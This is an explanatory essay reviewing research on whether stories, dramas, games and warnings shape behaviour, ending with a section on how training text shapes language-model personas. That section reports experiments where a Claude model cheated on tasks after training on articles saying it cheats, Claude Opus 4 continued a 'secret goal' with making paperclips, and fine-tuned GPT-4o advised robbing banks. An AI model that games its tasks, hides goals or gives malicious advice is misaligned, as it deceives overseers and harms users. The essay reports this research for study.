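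These studies measured what people thought of the exemplar, not whether they followed the example. Someone might resent vegetarians and still eat less meat, just as the children who called Rocky wicked still wanted to be like him. A character in a novel is also less likely than a colleague to cause this resentment, because a character can't look down on the reader. Still, these findings are a good reason not to write exemplars who lecture everyone around them.

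### Moral elevation

Jonathan Haidt introduced the term "moral elevation" to psychology. He describes this uplifting response to goodness as a warmth in the chest and a wish to become a better person. *Elevation Leads to Altruistic Behavior* (Schnall, Roper and Fessler, 2010) tested whether people act on this wish.

In the first experiment, some participants watched a clip from *The Oprah Winfrey Show* in which musicians thanked the mentors who had changed their lives. Others watched part of a nature documentary. The first group was more likely to volunteer for another study without pay. Volunteering only shows an intention to help, so in the second experiment the researchers measured actual help. They also added a group who watched a comedy, to check whether any pleasant feeling would have the same effect. Afterwards the experimenter asked each participant to help by working through a tedious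 set of mathematics problems, and said they could stop whenever they liked. Participants who had watched the uplifting clip worked for about twice as long as those in either of the other groups.

This would be good evidence of far transfer, since doing sums for a researcher has little in common with mentoring a musician. The sums also took up participants' time. But both experiments were small, and a large difference in a small sample often shrinks when researchers repeat the study.

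Later experiments support the general idea. *Testing the Prosocial Effectiveness of the Prototypical Moral Emotions* (Van de Vyver and Abrams, 2015) found that elevation increased donations to charity, whereas outrage did not. *Prosocial Modeling* (Jung et al., 2020) pooled 88 studies in which people saw or heard about someone being helpful, and found an average effect of 0.45 on their own helpfulness. However, this meta-analysis covers examples of every kind, many of which probably did not produce elevation, so it is evidence that good examples encourage helping, but not that elevation is the reason.

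### Does literary fiction teach people to understand others?

In 2013, David Kidd and Emanuele Castano published five experiments in *Science* under the title *Reading Literary Fiction Improves Theory of Mind*. Theory of mind is the ability to work out what other people think and feel. Kidd and Castano argued that literary fiction exercises this ability because it leaves readers to infer what its characters are thinking, while popular fiction relies more on predictable characters.

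Participants read literary fiction, popular fiction, non-fiction or nothing. The readings were extracts or short stories that took a few minutes, and the literary ones were mostly by prize-winning or critically admired writers. The main test, Reading the Mind in the Eyes, uses 36 photographs of people's eyes. For each one, the participant picks which of four words best describes what the person is thinking or feeling. Readers of literary fiction scored slightly higher on average than the other groups.

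The finding received wide press coverage, and three research groups tried to repeat it. Maria Eugenia Panero and colleagues (2016) combined the groups' results, from 792 participants, in *Does Reading a Single Passage of Literary Fiction Really Improve Theory of Mind?* and found no advantage for literary fiction over popular fiction, non-fiction or no reading. People who were familiar with more fiction authors did score higher, but that may be because people who are good at understanding others enjoy novels more.

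Kidd and Castano replied in 2017 that the replications were flawed. They argued that some participants had spent too little time on the texts to have read them, and that random assignment had failed in part of the data. Panero and colleagues answered that the data still did not support the original claim. Kidd and Castano's point about reading time is reasonable, since a text can't affect someone who hasn't read it. But excluding people after the experiment risks biasing the comparison, because those who abandon a difficult literary story may differ from those who abandon a magazine article.

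Colin Camerer and colleagues then repeated Kidd and Castano's comparison with non-fiction, along with 20 other social science experiments from *Nature* and *Science*, using much larger samples. In *Evaluating the Replicability of Social Science Experiments* (2018), they report that 13 of the 21 replicated, but Kidd and Castano's did not.

Pooled results are more favourable to fiction in general. *Fiction Reading Has a Small Positive Impact on Social Cognition* (David Dodell-Feder and Diana Tamir, 2018) combined 14 experiments and found an average effect of about 0.15 standard deviations. *Cognitive Effects and Correlates of Reading Fiction* (Lena Wimmer and colleagues, 2024) found an effect of 0.14 across 70 experiments on a wider range of mental abilities. With an effect of that size, a randomly chosen fiction reader would outscore a randomly chosen person from the comparison group about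 54% of the time, and publication bias could account for some of that advantage.

Wimmer and colleagues also pooled 114 correlational studies of how much people read over their lives. Fiction reading was more closely related to verbal and general mental ability than to empathy or understanding others. Years of reading might therefore raise a person's score on the eyes test by improving their vocabulary rather than their understanding of others, because someone who doesn't know the word "despondent" will struggle to choose it.

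Reading a few pages of a literary story therefore probably doesn't make people noticeably better at understanding others. Reading novels over a lifetime might, but the evidence for that is only correlational. Even if reading does improve understanding, it may not make people kinder, since they can also use that understanding to deceive others. Dan Johnson came closer to testing kindness in *Transportation into a Story Increases Empathy, Prosocial Behavior, and Perceptual Bias toward Fearful Expressions* (2012). People who had been more absorbed in a short story were more likely to help when the experimenter dropped some pens. But Johnson didn't randomly assign people to be absorbed, so those who helped may have been more sympathetic to begin with, and helping took only a few seconds.

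## How much of the effect survives replication and time?

Stories and dramas that set a good example seem to have a small but real effect on people, which usually shrinks over the following weeks. Many other ways of improving people's attitudes have held up less well, and their effects turned out much smaller in large experiments. Researchers still disagree about whether prosocial video games have any effect.

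### How publication bias inflates an effect

Suppose a programme makes children very slightly more generous, with a true d of 0.1, and a researcher tests it on two groups of 25. By the usual standard, the result is statistically significant if chance alone would produce a difference that large less than 5% of the time. The smallest d that passes is the cut-off for the test (2.01 for groups of this size) multiplied by the standard error of d:

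2.01 × √(1/25 + 1/25) = 2.01 × 0.283 ≈ 0.57

Since the true effect is only 0.1, the researcher needs a lucky sample to reach 0.57, which happens in only about one experiment in 20. If journals publish only those experiments, every published effect will be more than five times the true effect, and the average will be about 0.7. A meta-analysis of the published papers would then show a large effect with high confidence, even though nobody had cheated.

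With 1,000 children in each group, the smallest significant effect is about 0.09. Roughly 60% of experiments would reach significance, and the average published effect would be about 0.13, close to the true effect. One sign of publication bias is therefore that small studies report larger effects than big ones. Preregistration, in which researchers publish their predictions and planned analysis before collecting data, makes it harder to hide a failed experiment or to change the analysis until the result is significant.

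### Larger studies and smaller effects

In *Prejudice Reduction* (2020), Paluck, Porat and colleagues looked for this pattern in experiments on reducing prejudice, which they grouped by the number of people treated.

| People treated | Studies | Average d |
|---|---|---|
| 25 or fewer | 74 | 0.61 |
| 26 to 34 | 74 | 0.42 |
| 35 to 48 | 75 | 0.37 |
| 49 to 77 | 70 | 0.34 |
| 78 or more | 73 | 0.19 |

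They illustrate the difference with someone who rates their warmth towards black people at 40 on a scale from 0 to 100. The smallest studies imply that a typical treatment would raise this rating to 53, while the largest imply an increase to 44.

When Paluck and colleagues extended the trend of smaller effects in larger studies to a hypothetical study of unlimited size, the predicted effect was close to zero. That estimate is probably too low, since the largest studies did find an effect. Treatments can also have truly larger effects in small studies, because it's easier to give 20 people an intensive programme than 200. But 76% of the experiments tested brief, cheap treatments, so this can't explain much of the trend.

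One of those treatments asks people to spend a few minutes imagining a pleasant meeting with a member of another group. A well-known experiment on this treatment found an effect of 0.86. When the Many Labs project repeated the experiment in many laboratories, the average effect was 0.10.

Entertainment was an exception. Twelve experiments with films, songs, soap operas and other entertainment had an average effect of 0.43, and the five larger ones averaged 0.38. But five is a small number of experiments, and the experiments mostly measured attitudes.

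Rahmani, Montano and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence in *The persuasive effects of narrative entertainment*. They pooled 77 experiments on films, television and radio dramas, with 24,380 participants, and found no tendency for smaller studies to report larger effects. Compared with no message or an unrelated one, the average effect was 0.24 overall and 0.21 for behaviour (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.41). They didn't preregister the analysis. It also isn't independent of the one by Paluck and colleagues, because Donald Green worked on both and they share some experiments.

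The effect also depended on where people watched or listened, averaging 0.32 in laboratories but only 0.11 in field experiments (interval −0.08 to 0.30). The effect of a real broadcast is probably closer to the field result, because people at home can talk through a programme or turn it off.

Paluck concluded that radio drama in Rwanda worked by changing perceived norms. Rahmani and colleagues found an average effect on norms of 0.06, but the interval ran from −0.19 to 0.30, so the result neither confirms nor refutes her explanation.

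### Prosocial video games

In 2010, Greitemeyer and Osswald reported that playing a video game for eight minutes could make people more helpful. Some participants played *Lemmings*, in which the player saves small creatures from marching off cliffs. Others played *Lamers*, a parody in which the player kills the creatures, or the puzzle game *Tetris*. The experimenter then spilled some pens, as if by accident. Of the *Lemmings* players, 67% helped pick them up, compared with 33% of the *Tetris* players and 28% of the *Lamers* players.

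Tear and Nielsen (2013), in *Failure to Demonstrate That Playing Violent Video Games Diminishes Prosocial Behavior*, expected modern games and longer play to have larger effects. In their first experiment, 64 students played one of four games for 20 minutes. Eight of the 32 who played a violent game (*Grand Theft Auto IV* or *Call of Duty*) helped with the pens, as did eight of the 32 who played a non-violent one (a zoo game or the puzzle game *Portal 2*).

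Those students had filled in questionnaires for five to ten minutes before the pens fell, which might have given the effect time to wear off. In the second experiment, the pens fell almost immediately after another 64 students had played *Grand Theft Auto IV* or *Portal 2*. The *Grand Theft Auto* players helped slightly more often, but the difference could easily be chance. Students helped much more often when the pens fell during the session (75%) than when the session seemed to be over and they were leaving (31%).

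The third experiment repeated the original comparison between *Lemmings* and *Lamers*, with eight minutes of play. This time, 9 of the 16 *Lemmings* players and 11 of the 16 *Lamers* players helped.

Tear and Nielsen's groups of 16 were too small to establish that the true differences are slight. They argue that their groups were large enough, because the differences they observed would take hundreds or thousands of participants to become significant, but this assumes that the true differences are as slight as the observed ones. In the third experiment, a rough 95% confidence interval runs from 46 percentage points in favour of the violent game to 21 points in favour of the prosocial one. This excludes the original 39-point difference but not a useful effect. The original experiment's groups were about as small, so its result was just as imprecise, and a true difference of 10 to 20 points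 would be compatible with both experiments.

A year later, Greitemeyer and Mügge published *Video games do affect social outcomes* (2014), a meta-analysis of 98 studies with 36,965 participants. They found that prosocial games increased helping and reduced aggression, while violent games did the opposite. The results held in experiments, correlational studies and longitudinal studies, which follow the same people over time. This is stronger evidence than any one pen-drop experiment, although publication bias can affect all three kinds of study.

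### Do kinder children choose kinder games?

In *Long-Term Relations Among Prosocial-Media Use, Empathy, and Prosocial Behavior*, Prot, Gentile and colleagues (2014) asked 2,202 adolescents and young adults in seven countries to name their favourite television programmes, films and games, and to rate how often the characters help each other. Those who used more prosocial media described themselves as more helpful. This association was similar across countries, and differences in empathy statistically accounted for it.

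As with the television surveys, kind people may prefer kind media. They may also notice more kindness in whatever they watch, which could affect the results because the participants rated the media themselves. Prot and colleagues reply that such ratings agree closely with experts' ratings.

Their second study is a better test of whether kind children just choose kind games. They questioned 3,034 Singaporean children and adolescents once a year for three years. Playing more prosocial games predicted greater empathy and, through it, more helping later. Children whose use of such games changed also tended to change in how helpful they were, which a fixed difference in kindness between children can't easily explain. But something else, such as a child's friends, may have changed at the same time, and about a quarter of the children had dropped out by the third year.

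Both studies also measured helping by how strongly participants agreed with statements like "I would spend time and money to help those in need." A child who has come to think of himself as helpful will agree more strongly whether or not he helps anyone.

### Do small effects reflect behaviour or method?

The psychologist Christopher Ferguson has long argued that research on video games exaggerates their influence. In *Do Angry Birds Make for Angry Children?* (2015), he pooled 101 studies of children and adolescents. Playing video games had a correlation of 0.06 with increased aggression and 0.04 with reduced prosocial behaviour. The second correlation is equivalent to a d of about 0.08. If two groups differed by that much, a randomly chosen child from the more prosocial group would score higher than one from the other group about 52% of the time.

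Ferguson thinks effects this small matter little in practice, and that poor methods may account for some of them. One of his complaints is that many studies use poorly standardised measures, which give researchers too much freedom. For example, a researcher who drops some pens could measure how many people help, how many pens they pick up or how quickly they start. If these three measures were unrelated, a game with no effect would still have a 14% chance of producing at least one significant result, rather than 5%. The measures overlap, so the figure would be lower, but researchers also make many other choices that can raise it.

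Greitemeyer and Osswald can partly answer Tear and Nielsen's failed replication, because they found effects on several kinds of helping. People who had played prosocial games were also more willing to take part in further experiments and to help a woman whose ex-boyfriend was harassing her. Tear and Nielsen concede that failing to replicate one measure should not discredit the others.

Participants may also guess the purpose of a study and behave as they think the researcher wants. Someone who is asked about helpfulness right after spending eight minutes rescuing lemmings in a video game can probably guess why. The pen-drop test is supposed to avoid this by looking like an accident, and none of Tear and Nielsen's participants reported suspecting the true aim. Participants can more easily guess the purpose of the questionnaires used in long-term studies.

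The two meta-analyses conflict less than their titles suggest. In a single sample of 36,965 people, a correlation of 0.02 would be statistically significant, so Greitemeyer and Mügge can be right that games have an effect while Ferguson is right that it is tiny. Ferguson's figures also describe video games in general and violent games in particular, so they are not a direct test of games designed around helping.

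A correlation of 0.04 could come from a slight flaw in the questionnaires or from a real but slight influence on millions of children, and its size doesn't show which. Larger preregistered experiments that measured helping that requires a sacrifice would be more informative than another meta-analysis of the same studies. The 2018 meta-analysis of prosocial media, which included games, found no effect on donating or volunteering, which is a reason to doubt that such experiments would find much.

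### How quickly persuasion fades

Political advertising provides some of the best evidence on how long persuasion lasts, because campaigns buy a great deal of it and researchers know when and where it ran. *How Quickly We Forget* (Hill, Lo and colleagues, 2013) compared advertising records with surveys of American voters. In the 2000 presidential election, the effect of an advertisement had a half-life of about four days. In the 2006 elections for governor and Congress, the effects were larger at first but had a half-life of only one or two days, and none seemed to last.

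With a constant half-life of four days, less than 1% of an effect would remain after four weeks. Hill and colleagues nevertheless found that a small part of the effect of the presidential advertisements lasted at least six weeks. They suggest that most people form an opinion when asked for one, using whatever they remember, so the effect disappears once they forget the advertisement. A few people, they suggest, evaluate the message as they receive it and store the conclusion, which can outlast their memory of the message.

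Even a short-lived effect can matter if people act before it fades. Hill and colleagues found the same rapid decay in actual votes, so advertisements shown shortly before the election did change how people voted. But an AI's disposition has to last much longer than the effects of these advertisements.

Repetition can keep an effect going. If each day's advertisement added the same amount and the effects had a half-life of four days, the total would level off at about six times the effect of one advertisement, then fade with the same half-life once the campaign stopped. On this model, a child who watches a prosocial programme every day could be kinder for as long as she keeps watching, without having changed in any lasting way.

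The effects of repeated messages may not simply add up. In *Repeated Messaging Increases the Durability of Political Persuasion*, researchers gave 2,588 people either one or three messages about climate change. Three messages were no more persuasive than one at first, but their effect faded more slowly. A week later, 83% of it remained, compared with 32% of the effect of a single message. After eight weeks this advantage was gone, and only 6% to 8% of people were still persuaded.

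Forgetting may not explain all of this apparent fading. Alexander Coppock's *The Persistence of Survey Experimental Treatment Effects* describes the hypothesis that participants first give the answer they think researchers want, then feel less pressure to do so later. If so, a test given immediately after a programme overstates what people learned from it.

### Do the effects of stories last longer, or even grow?

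Stories may have longer-lasting effects than advertisements. In 2007, Appel and Richter argued that the persuasive advantage of stories might even grow with time. One possible reason is that people absorbed in a story keep thinking about it for days. But the effects of stories might also fade faster, because absorbed readers evaluate the message less carefully and so may have less of a considered conclusion to remember.

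Oschatz and Marker (2020), in *Long-term Persuasive Effects in Narrative Communication Research*, tested these predictions with 14 experiments that compared a single story with a non-narrative message, such as a brochure. The story's advantage was 0.14 immediately afterwards and 0.16 after delays of one day to six months. The difference is not statistically significant, so the analysis doesn't support the claim that the advantage grows.

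A steady advantage also doesn't mean that the story's own effect lasted. In a hypothetical example, a story's effect falls from 0.44 to 0.26 while a brochure's falls from 0.30 to 0.10. The story's advantage rises from 0.14 to 0.16, although both effects have shrunk considerably.

Oschatz and Marker conclude that the advantage persists, but one of their results casts doubt on this. Across studies, the advantage fell by 0.002 for each additional day of delay. They describe this as close to zero, but over two months it adds up to 0.12, most of the average advantage. Absorption explained a little of the immediate effects, but they found no sign that it explained the delayed ones.

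Rahmani and colleagues compared dramas with no message or an unrelated one, so their results are better evidence of whether the effects themselves last. The average effect was 0.27 in immediate tests and 0.20 in tests more than a day later, a difference that could be due to chance. This comparison may overstate how well the effects last, because the delayed group combines delays of a few days with delays of up to two years, and the immediate and delayed results come largely from different studies. In almost all the studies that measured both short-term and long-term effects, the effects declined, although some were still detectable more than a year later.

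## Why do audiences learn lessons that nobody intended?

Young children often miss a story's lesson because they remember the events rather than the general point, and many stories are mostly about the bad behaviour that the ending corrects. Teenagers and adults follow plots more easily, but they may side with the wrong character, or conclude from a warning that everyone else is already doing what it warns against. There is good evidence that children miss lessons, but the evidence that well-meant messages make people behave worse is weaker, and some of it comes from a single small study.

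### Be kind to three-legged dogs

In 2008, Mares and Acosta showed kindergarten children, most of them aged five, an episode of the cartoon *Clifford the Big Red Dog*. According to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *On Kids' TV, Get With the Program*, Clifford and his friends meet a three-legged dog in the 10-minute episode. They are afraid of him and worry that he will make them sick, until he tells them he just wants to be friends.

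A children's television episode was meant to teach viewers to accept people who are different. Ostrov, Gentile and Mullins (2013), in *Evaluating the effect of educational media exposure on aggression in early childhood*, report that only 19% of the children identified this lesson. According to Walker and Lombrozo (2017), in *Explaining the moral of the story*, the children did poorly both at picking the lesson from a list and at picking another episode that taught it. In their own words, they gave answers like "You should be kind to three-legged dogs." Others remembered the fear of disease, including a child quoted in Utne Reader's *Mixed Messages in Children's Television Programming* who thought the lesson was to be careful not to get germs.

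A child who learns to be kind to three-legged dogs has learned something true, but the lesson is too narrow to help a classmate in a wheelchair. Learning to avoid germs is worse, because the child may then avoid the classmate.

Older children also get distracted by surface details. Walker and Lombrozo describe a study in which third- and fifth-graders heard a story about someone who stops for petrol, gets too much change and returns it. When asked to pick another story with the same theme, they most often chose one about paying a restaurant bill and getting change, rather than one about returning sweets that belonged to someone else. The third-graders did no better than chance. *The Role of Book Features in Young Children's Transfer of Information* suggests that morals are especially hard to learn because children have to connect events from different parts of a story.

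Children who can't state a lesson may still be able to use it. In one of Walker and Lombrozo's experiments, some of the five- and six-year-olds heard a story about working together and answered only simple questions about what happened. The experimenter then said that she and her brother each had a dollar and wanted to buy their mother flowers, but the big bunch cost two dollars. Across this story and another about accepting people who are different, 13% of these children could state the moral, but 63% gave advice that fitted it. However, every child in the experiment heard a story, and many might have suggested sharing the cost without one.

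### When the quarrel comes before the reconciliation

Drama needs a problem, which usually takes longer to show than the solution. In UC Davis' *Moral Lessons in Children's Television Programs May Require Extra Explanation*, Drew Cingel, who studies children's media, says that in 12 minutes of a programme, children often see nine minutes of exclusion or some other problem and at most three minutes of solution. If children learn from whatever they see most, such a programme could teach them to exclude others.

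In 1980, Silverman and Sprafkin tested the effects of *Sesame Street* scenes meant to encourage cooperation. Young children who saw characters quarrel and then settle the quarrel cooperated less in a game afterwards than children who had not seen the quarrels. This was one experiment with one game, so the finding needs support from other studies.

In 2006, Ostrov and two colleagues reported a similar pattern in everyday viewing. Among the 78 preschoolers they followed, those who used more educational media later showed more relational aggression (hurting people through their relationships, for example by shutting a child out of a game). The researchers suggested that many educational programmes are about friends who fall out and make up only at the end, and that young children copy the falling out because they don't connect it with the ending.

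In 2013, Ostrov and colleagues repeated the study with 38 children. Parents estimated how many hours their child spent on television, films and games and rated how educational these were, and the researchers multiplied the hours by the rating to get a score. About four months later, children with higher scores showed more relational aggression than their earlier behaviour would predict, according to both observers and teachers. The scores had no such link with physical aggression.

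But the link between educational media and later relational aggression became significant only after the researchers adjusted for age, sex, family background and earlier aggression, and such adjustments are unreliable with 38 children. The simple correlation was 0.21 in the observers' records and 0.01 in the teachers' ratings, and neither was significant. The researchers also didn't measure how many quarrels the programmes contained, so they couldn't test their explanation.

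A much larger study found no sign that mixing good and bad conduct does harm. Swit, Gath and colleagues (2026), in *Early exposure to aggressive and prosocial television content*, followed 5,338 children in New Zealand and counted the aggressive and prosocial acts in 22 programmes popular with them at age two. The combination did not predict conduct problems, trouble with other children or prosocial behaviour at age two, or how these changed up to age eight. But the researchers counted how often each kind of act appeared without recording whether the aggression came first. They also didn't measure relational aggression separately, and two-year-olds may follow too little of a plot to learn either lesson.

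Bonus (2017), in *The influence of exposure to scientific inaccuracies in children's educational television*, ran an experiment on a similar problem in science programmes. Some of the 78 children, aged three to five, saw clips that presented a misconception and then corrected it. They gave no better explanations than children who had not yet seen any clip, whereas children who saw only the facts did somewhat better. The misconception seems to have cancelled the benefit of the clip, but it did not make the children more likely to believe it. Bad conduct may be harder to counteract than a mistake about science, because a quarrel can show a child how to get what she wants.

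The best evidence that such stories can do harm comes from a second experiment by Mares and Acosta, published in 2010. They randomly assigned 128 children aged four to six to watch one of two episodes in which characters are hostile at first and then become friends, or an episode on an unrelated subject. Without added explanation, one of the hostile-then-friendly episodes had no significant effect on children's willingness to include others, and the other made them less willing. Each of the five groups had only about 25 children, so the harmful effect also needs replication. Such stories may more often have no effect. The Conversation's *How Does Children's Programming Make the Moral of the Story Stick?* describes another *Clifford* episode, in which a town rejects Clifford for being too big and then accepts him. Watching it didn't make children more willing to play with disabled or overweight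 children.

### Explaining the lesson to children

In the 2010 experiment, Mares and Acosta also tested a remedy, adding short explanations to some copies of the two episodes. With the explanations, the first episode made children more inclusive and the second no longer made them less inclusive. These differences went along with differences in how the children interpreted the episodes, as one would expect if misunderstanding was the problem.

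Cingel and his colleagues explained the lesson to some children before the programme began. The California Aggie's *Explaining moral lessons in media can help children behave more prosocially* (2019) describes how two groups watched an episode of the Disney cartoon *Sofia the First* after a 30-second introduction, which gave one group a general overview and told the other the lesson explicitly. UC Davis reports that most children without the explicit introduction expressed more negative attitudes towards other children, such as a child in a wheelchair or an obese child. Since both groups watched the episode, the comparison can't show whether the episode alone did any harm. Children who have just heard an adult say that they should include everyone may also repeat it to please the researcher.

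Children may learn a story's moral better by explaining its events than by being told the moral. Walker and Lombrozo asked some children to explain events in the story, such as why a character was sad, and told others the moral. They compared both groups with the children who had answered only simple questions.

| What the experimenter did | Could state the moral | Applied it to a real problem |
|---|---|---|
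| Asked simple questions about events | 13% | 63% |
| Told the child the moral | 34% | 72% |
| Asked the child to explain events | 41% | 84% |

The differences between the last two rows could be due to chance, but across all five tests, the children who explained did significantly better than those who heard the moral. Only 9% of them mentioned the moral when explaining the end of the story. Walker and Lombrozo think that looking for an explanation made children pay attention to the general pattern, even when they didn't find the right answer. But these tests measured reasoning rather than conduct.

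Parents can also explain a programme. In 2016, Eric Rasmussen and his colleagues reported on 127 children aged two to six who had watched either the cartoon *Daniel Tiger's Neighborhood* or a nature programme for two weeks. *Daniel Tiger* improved children's social and emotional skills, such as empathy and recognising emotions, only if their parents regularly talked with them about what they watched. But the researchers did not randomly assign parents to do this, and parents who discuss television probably also talk more with their children about feelings.

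In an experiment Wilson describes, researchers encouraged some primary-school children to think about the victim while watching a violent cartoon. Compared with children who had no guidance, these children liked the attacker less and thought the violence less justified, and the boys were less aggressive afterwards. A brief prompt can therefore change what children learn, even from a programme that sets no good example.

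Another solution is to leave out the conflict. In one experiment, 64 children aged three to five watched one-minute videos of songs or watched nothing. Those who saw a song about helping others helped more afterwards, while a song about loving others had no effect. This is near transfer, since the helping song was about the same behaviour that the researchers measured. But in a companion experiment, a full story about helping didn't change children's behaviour, and few of them understood it.

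### Seeing what one already believes

Adults can understand every scene of a programme and still disagree about its message. The American sitcom *All in the Family*, which began in 1971, made fun of Archie Bunker, a bigot who constantly argued with his liberal son-in-law, Mike. Neil Vidmar and Milton Rokeach surveyed 237 American teenagers and 168 Canadian adults about the programme in 1974. More prejudiced viewers were more likely to admire Archie rather than Mike and to think that Archie won the arguments.

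Heather LaMarre and colleagues found something similar in *The Irony of Satire* (2009). They showed 332 people a clip of Stephen Colbert, a comedian who played a conservative commentator to mock such commentators. Conservatives and liberals found him equally funny, but conservatives were more likely to think he was only pretending to joke and meant what he said.

Neither study shows that the satire made anyone more prejudiced or more conservative. Archie's admirers were probably bigoted before they saw the programme, and it may simply have failed to change their minds.

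Wilson reports a possible case of people with different views drawing different lessons from a children's programme. *Rechov Sumsum/Shara'a Simsim*, a version of *Sesame Street* for Israeli and Palestinian children, showed characters from the two sides visiting each other. Four months after it began, Jewish and Palestinian children in Israel had more positive attitudes to Arabs, but Palestinian children outside Israel had more negative attitudes to Jews. The researchers didn't record which children had watched the programme, so events in the region may have caused these changes.

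The children's existing views are a less convincing explanation of Mares and Acosta's results. Random assignment should have spread those views evenly across the groups, so they can't by themselves explain why one group became less inclusive than another. They could matter only if most of the children were already wary of people who are different and the hostile scenes confirmed that wariness.

### Warnings that make bad conduct seem normal

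A warning usually mentions the behaviour it is meant to prevent, and may suggest that the behaviour is common. If people follow perceived norms, this gives them a reason to do the same. Robert Cialdini and colleagues tested the idea at Petrified Forest National Park in Arizona, where visitors steal pieces of fossilised wood. They left marked pieces beside the paths and put up different signs. Visitors stole 7.92% of the pieces when the sign said that many past visitors had taken wood, and 1.67% when it only asked them not to take any.

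This comparison alone can't show that the first sign increased theft, because the second may have reduced it. A popular book that Cialdini co-wrote reports a theft rate of about 3% without a sign, which suggests that both happened. But this was one experiment in one park, and because everyone on a path at the same time saw the same sign, one family that stole a lot could have affected the result.

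A 2007 experiment on household electricity supports the same explanation. Wesley Schultz, Cialdini and colleagues told Californian households how their consumption compared with their neighbours'. Households that had been using less than average then used more, unless the researchers added a smiling face to show approval. These households moved towards what they had learned was normal without being told to.

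The most expensive example is the American government's campaign against teenage drug use, which cost almost a billion dollars between 1998 and 2004. Robert Hornik and colleagues evaluated it in 2008 using a national survey that began with 8,117 young people and questioned them up to four times. Most of their analyses found no effect. In some rounds, however, those who had seen more of the advertisements were later less determined to avoid marijuana, and in one round they were more likely to have started using it. The confidence interval for the result on starting use reached zero, and when researchers run many analyses, a few will suggest harm by chance. The study is therefore much better evidence that the campaign failed than that it backfired.

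If the campaign did backfire, there are at least two possible reasons. Teenagers may have resented being told what to do, or the constant advertisements may have convinced them that everyone else was using marijuana. Only the second explanation predicts that teenagers who saw more advertisements would think drug use more common, and a doctoral thesis by Lela Jacobsohn found this pattern in the same survey. But the pattern could also arise if teenagers whose friends use marijuana are more likely to notice and remember advertisements about it.

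## How could text about good conduct change a language model?

Text about good conduct could give a language model more good characters to draw on, and make it more likely to play the assistant as one of them. Experiments show that training text can change an assistant's behaviour in situations the text never mentioned. But a model also learns to describe many characters it never behaves like, and researchers only partly understand what determines which characters it behaves like.

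### From predicting text to modelling characters

If someone has posted three sneering comments on a web forum, the fourth will probably be sneering too, so a model that has picked up on the person's manner will predict it better. Pretraining therefore teaches a model to represent real people as well as fictional characters. Marks and colleagues compare a pretrained model to an author who has to understand the psychology of many characters.

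Researchers can find traces of personas inside a model. As a model processes each token, it computes thousands of intermediate numbers called activations. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) had Olmo 3 write about a character who meant harm and one who was harmless, then calculated the difference between the average activations for the two. When they added this difference to the activations as the model wrote, its text became more malicious. They did the same for flattery, rudeness and humour.

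Researchers could first extract such differences after about 0.22% of pretraining, and those extracted early still worked on the finished assistant. Malice reached full strength early, while humour had barely appeared by the end of pretraining. Post-training therefore doesn't seem to build these traits from nothing. But the experiment shows only that researchers can push an assistant towards a persona from pretraining, not that its ordinary behaviour comes from one.

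### How post-training selects an assistant

The persona selection model, a theory from Marks and colleagues, holds that pretraining teaches a language model to simulate many characters, and that post-training then selects and refines one of them, the assistant. On this view, a conversation with a chatbot is a document like any other, in which the language model predicts what the assistant would write next.

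To predict the effect of a training example, Marks and colleagues suggest asking what sort of character would give that answer to that request. Training on the example should make the assistant more like that character. One version of this idea treats each example as evidence about who the assistant is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model starts with a 1% chance that the assistant is malicious and a 99% chance that it is careful. Malicious programmers leave a security hole in half of their programs, and careful ones in 1%. After training on one program with a hole, the chance that the assistant is malicious is

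(0.01 × 0.5) ÷ (0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.01) ≈ 34%

and after a second it is 96%. Real training makes many small adjustments rather than calculating this. Programmers can also leave holes through incompetence, so the real shift should be less extreme.

In this picture, stories about well-behaved AIs would lower the starting figure. If most of the AIs in a model's training data are trustworthy, the model should start with less than a 1% chance that its own assistant is malicious, and it would take more bad examples to raise that chance.

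Marks and colleagues think post-training does more than provide evidence about a character. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user was about to flip a coin to choose between a probability puzzle and a request for help poisoning a city's water. When predicting the user's next word, the model assigned a probability of 88% to "heads", which meant the puzzle, and 1% to "tails". Across many versions of this test, the pretrained model usually assigned about 50% to each. The assistant's preferences had affected a prediction about a coin, so post-training must have changed more than which character speaks in the assistant's turns.

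They are also unsure whether the assistant persona accounts for all of a chatbot's behaviour. Some people suspect that the underlying model has goals of its own and only plays the assistant. If so, good role models might improve how it plays the assistant without changing those goals.

### How statements about an AI can affect its behaviour

A model can learn a behaviour from a description without seeing examples. Marks and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment in which researchers trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. The training text contained no German answers by Pangolin, but the model responded in German when the researchers told it to respond as Pangolin.

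Text about bad conduct can change a model in the same way. In a 2025 experiment at Anthropic, researchers trained one copy of Claude on invented articles reporting that Claude constantly cheats on its tasks, and another on articles reporting that it never does. According to the AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, the first copy cheated more when it had the chance.

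Alex Turner, a Google DeepMind researcher who posts as TurnTrout, is concerned that training text shapes models' conduct by accident. In *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* (2025), he hypothesized that models become more likely to deceive or overpower people when they are trained on text about AIs that do so, whether that text is science fiction or research warning about such behaviour. He called the idea "pretty hypothetical" in Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*. Tice and colleagues later tested it by varying the text about AIs in models' pretraining data.

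Marks and colleagues give an example of a model borrowing from such stories. They started Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with a line about not revealing its "secret goal of", and the model continued with making paperclips. This is a stock goal of dangerous AIs in stories and thought experiments, and nothing in post-training is likely to have encouraged it. Because the researchers had already written that the assistant had a secret goal, the example shows where a model gets a sinister goal when the text implies one. It is much weaker evidence that the model has such a goal the rest of the time.

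### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a small set of examples. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, to write insecure code, and found that it also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI reproduced the effect and showed that training on bad advice also produces it. After they fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect car maintenance advice, they asked it for quick ways to make money, and it suggested robbing a bank, running a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

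Wang and colleagues then broke the model's activations down into simpler components and looked for those that fine-tuning had strengthened. One of these, which they called the "toxic persona", was already active when the model processed quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o malicious, and weakening it made the fine-tuned models better behaved. In another experiment, they gave a model only a score for each answer, with higher scores for bad advice. A score carries far less information than a written example, yet the model still became broadly malicious. This suggests that the model already had a malicious persona, which training only had to bring out.

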